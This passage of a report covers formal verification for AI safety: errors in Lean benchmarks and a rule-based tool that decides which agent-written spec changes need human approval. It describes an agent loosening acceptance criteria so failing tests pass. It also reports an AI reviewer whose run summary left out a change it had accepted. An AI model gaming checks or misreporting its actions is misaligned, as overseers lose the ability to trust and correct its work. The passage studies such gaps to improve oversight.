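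Expertise is also scarce. Garg prints the library's definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, and admits to being unable to tell whether it is right, despite having co-authored the paper it comes from. For now the project relies mainly on AI models to check the translations, and acknowledges that a model may repeat the mistakes of the agent that wrote the translations.

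Some of those mistakes would be serious in a safety specification. Agents sometimes made an intermediate step a condition of the theorem instead of proving it, much as an editor might add a convenient assumption to a world model.

### Defects in published Lean benchmarks

Collections of formal problems used to test AI provers should be among the better-checked Lean statements, because many groups work with them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five such collections in 13 released versions, with about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the program proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that a theorem's conditions contradicted each other.

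Neither number is an error rate. Several of the versions are copies of one another, so the same defect can count more than once. Many warnings are false alarms, because the checks flag any division unless they can prove that the divisor isn't zero. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398 proven problems, and its warnings include 199 statements that its creators entered as axioms, which a prover could cite as true.

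One defective problem required N to be the smallest period of a repeating sequence. In the Lean version, the condition was that no smaller number is a period. But zero counts as a period of every sequence in Lean, so the condition could never hold and the theorem was vacuous. Lean's arithmetic can also surprise people who read it as ordinary mathematics, because for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0 and dividing by zero gives 0.

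Defects in a formal statement can make a theorem too hard or too easy to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, because they were impossible to prove. After the corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Defects have also made a problem too easy. An AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the error until the proof turned out to be trivial. Designers of a gatekeeper worry about this kind of failure, which happened here without anyone trying to deceive.

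People had also changed these benchmarks without recording what the changes meant. The popular benchmark miniF2F exists in at least five versions with undocumented corrections, and researchers often don't report which one they used. The first version of ProofNet spelled out the definition of a "perfect set", and a later version used a definition that had since been added to Lean's library. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent. A tool that compared successive versions could have shown users which problems had changed in meaning.

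Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested AI models on 92 problems, many with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. Newer models may well do better. Even at that rate, a model could help choose which statements people should read, if they are willing to read several sound ones for each faulty one.

### Sorting changes by whether a person must approve them

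The Spec Growth Engine is a tool for projects in which AI agents write both the software and its specifications. It decides by fixed rules, without an AI model, which specification changes need a person's approval. The specifications are mostly ordinary prose, one file per component, listing what the component promises to other components and how to test it. Grabowski (2026), in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine*, gives four levels:

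| Level | Examples of changes | What happens when an agent makes one |
|---|---|---|
| HARD | Rewording or removing a promise that another component uses; any change to the project-wide rules | It waits for a person |
| SOFT | Adding a component or a promise; changing the acceptance criteria, which state what tests must show | The engine accepts it if its checks pass |
| AUTO | Changing the list of components that this one depends on | The engine's other checks decide |
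| NONE | Changing design notes | Nothing |

The engine automatically accepts every change at SOFT or below, as long as the specification files are well formed, the code uses only the components that its specification lists, and any component marked as verified has recorded test results. It can list the accepted changes with their diffs for a person to read later. The agent can keep working after a HARD change, but the components that the change affects can't count as verified until a person accepts it.

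The engine can't determine whether a reworded promise still means the same thing, so it treats any rewording as a possible break. When Grabowski had a specification shortened from 55 lines to 50 without changing its substance, the engine classed the edit as HARD. This is a safe mistake, but reviewers on a project that often tidies its specifications would have many cosmetic edits to check.

The SOFT level is riskier for safety work. If an agent's program failed a test, the agent could loosen the acceptance criterion behind that test, and the engine would accept the change automatically once the tests passed. In Grabowski's example, an AI model made a similar change when it narrowed a rule that identical runs must give identical output, so that the rule covered only runs with the same explicit starting number. That edit was sensible, and a person saved it, but in an agent's run the rules wouldn't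 have required anyone to look at it first.

The rules also treat additions as mild because a new guarantee can't break software that relies on the old ones. But in a safety specification, an addition may be a new permission, which a reviewer needs to see. Anyone adapting the engine for this purpose would have to sort changes by whether they weaken the specification rather than whether they disrupt other components.

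Grabowski tested the engine by building the same number-guessing game three times, once by hand with AI help and twice with agents. In the first build, all 43 tests and all the engine's checks passed, but an AI reviewer found three gaps. For example, the project's goal forbade connecting to the internet, but no test would fail if the game did so. The same AI model wrote and reviewed the specifications, so it may have missed other gaps.

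In the third build, Grabowski let the AI reviewer accept some HARD changes on a person's behalf, subject to later confirmation. It accepted one, but the summary at the end of the run left that decision out. A later check found the omission, and Grabowski has since fixed the summary. The three builds show that the engine runs as designed on a very small program. Grabowski didn't count how many changes the engine assigned to the wrong level, or test whether people make better decisions when they see only HARD changes.
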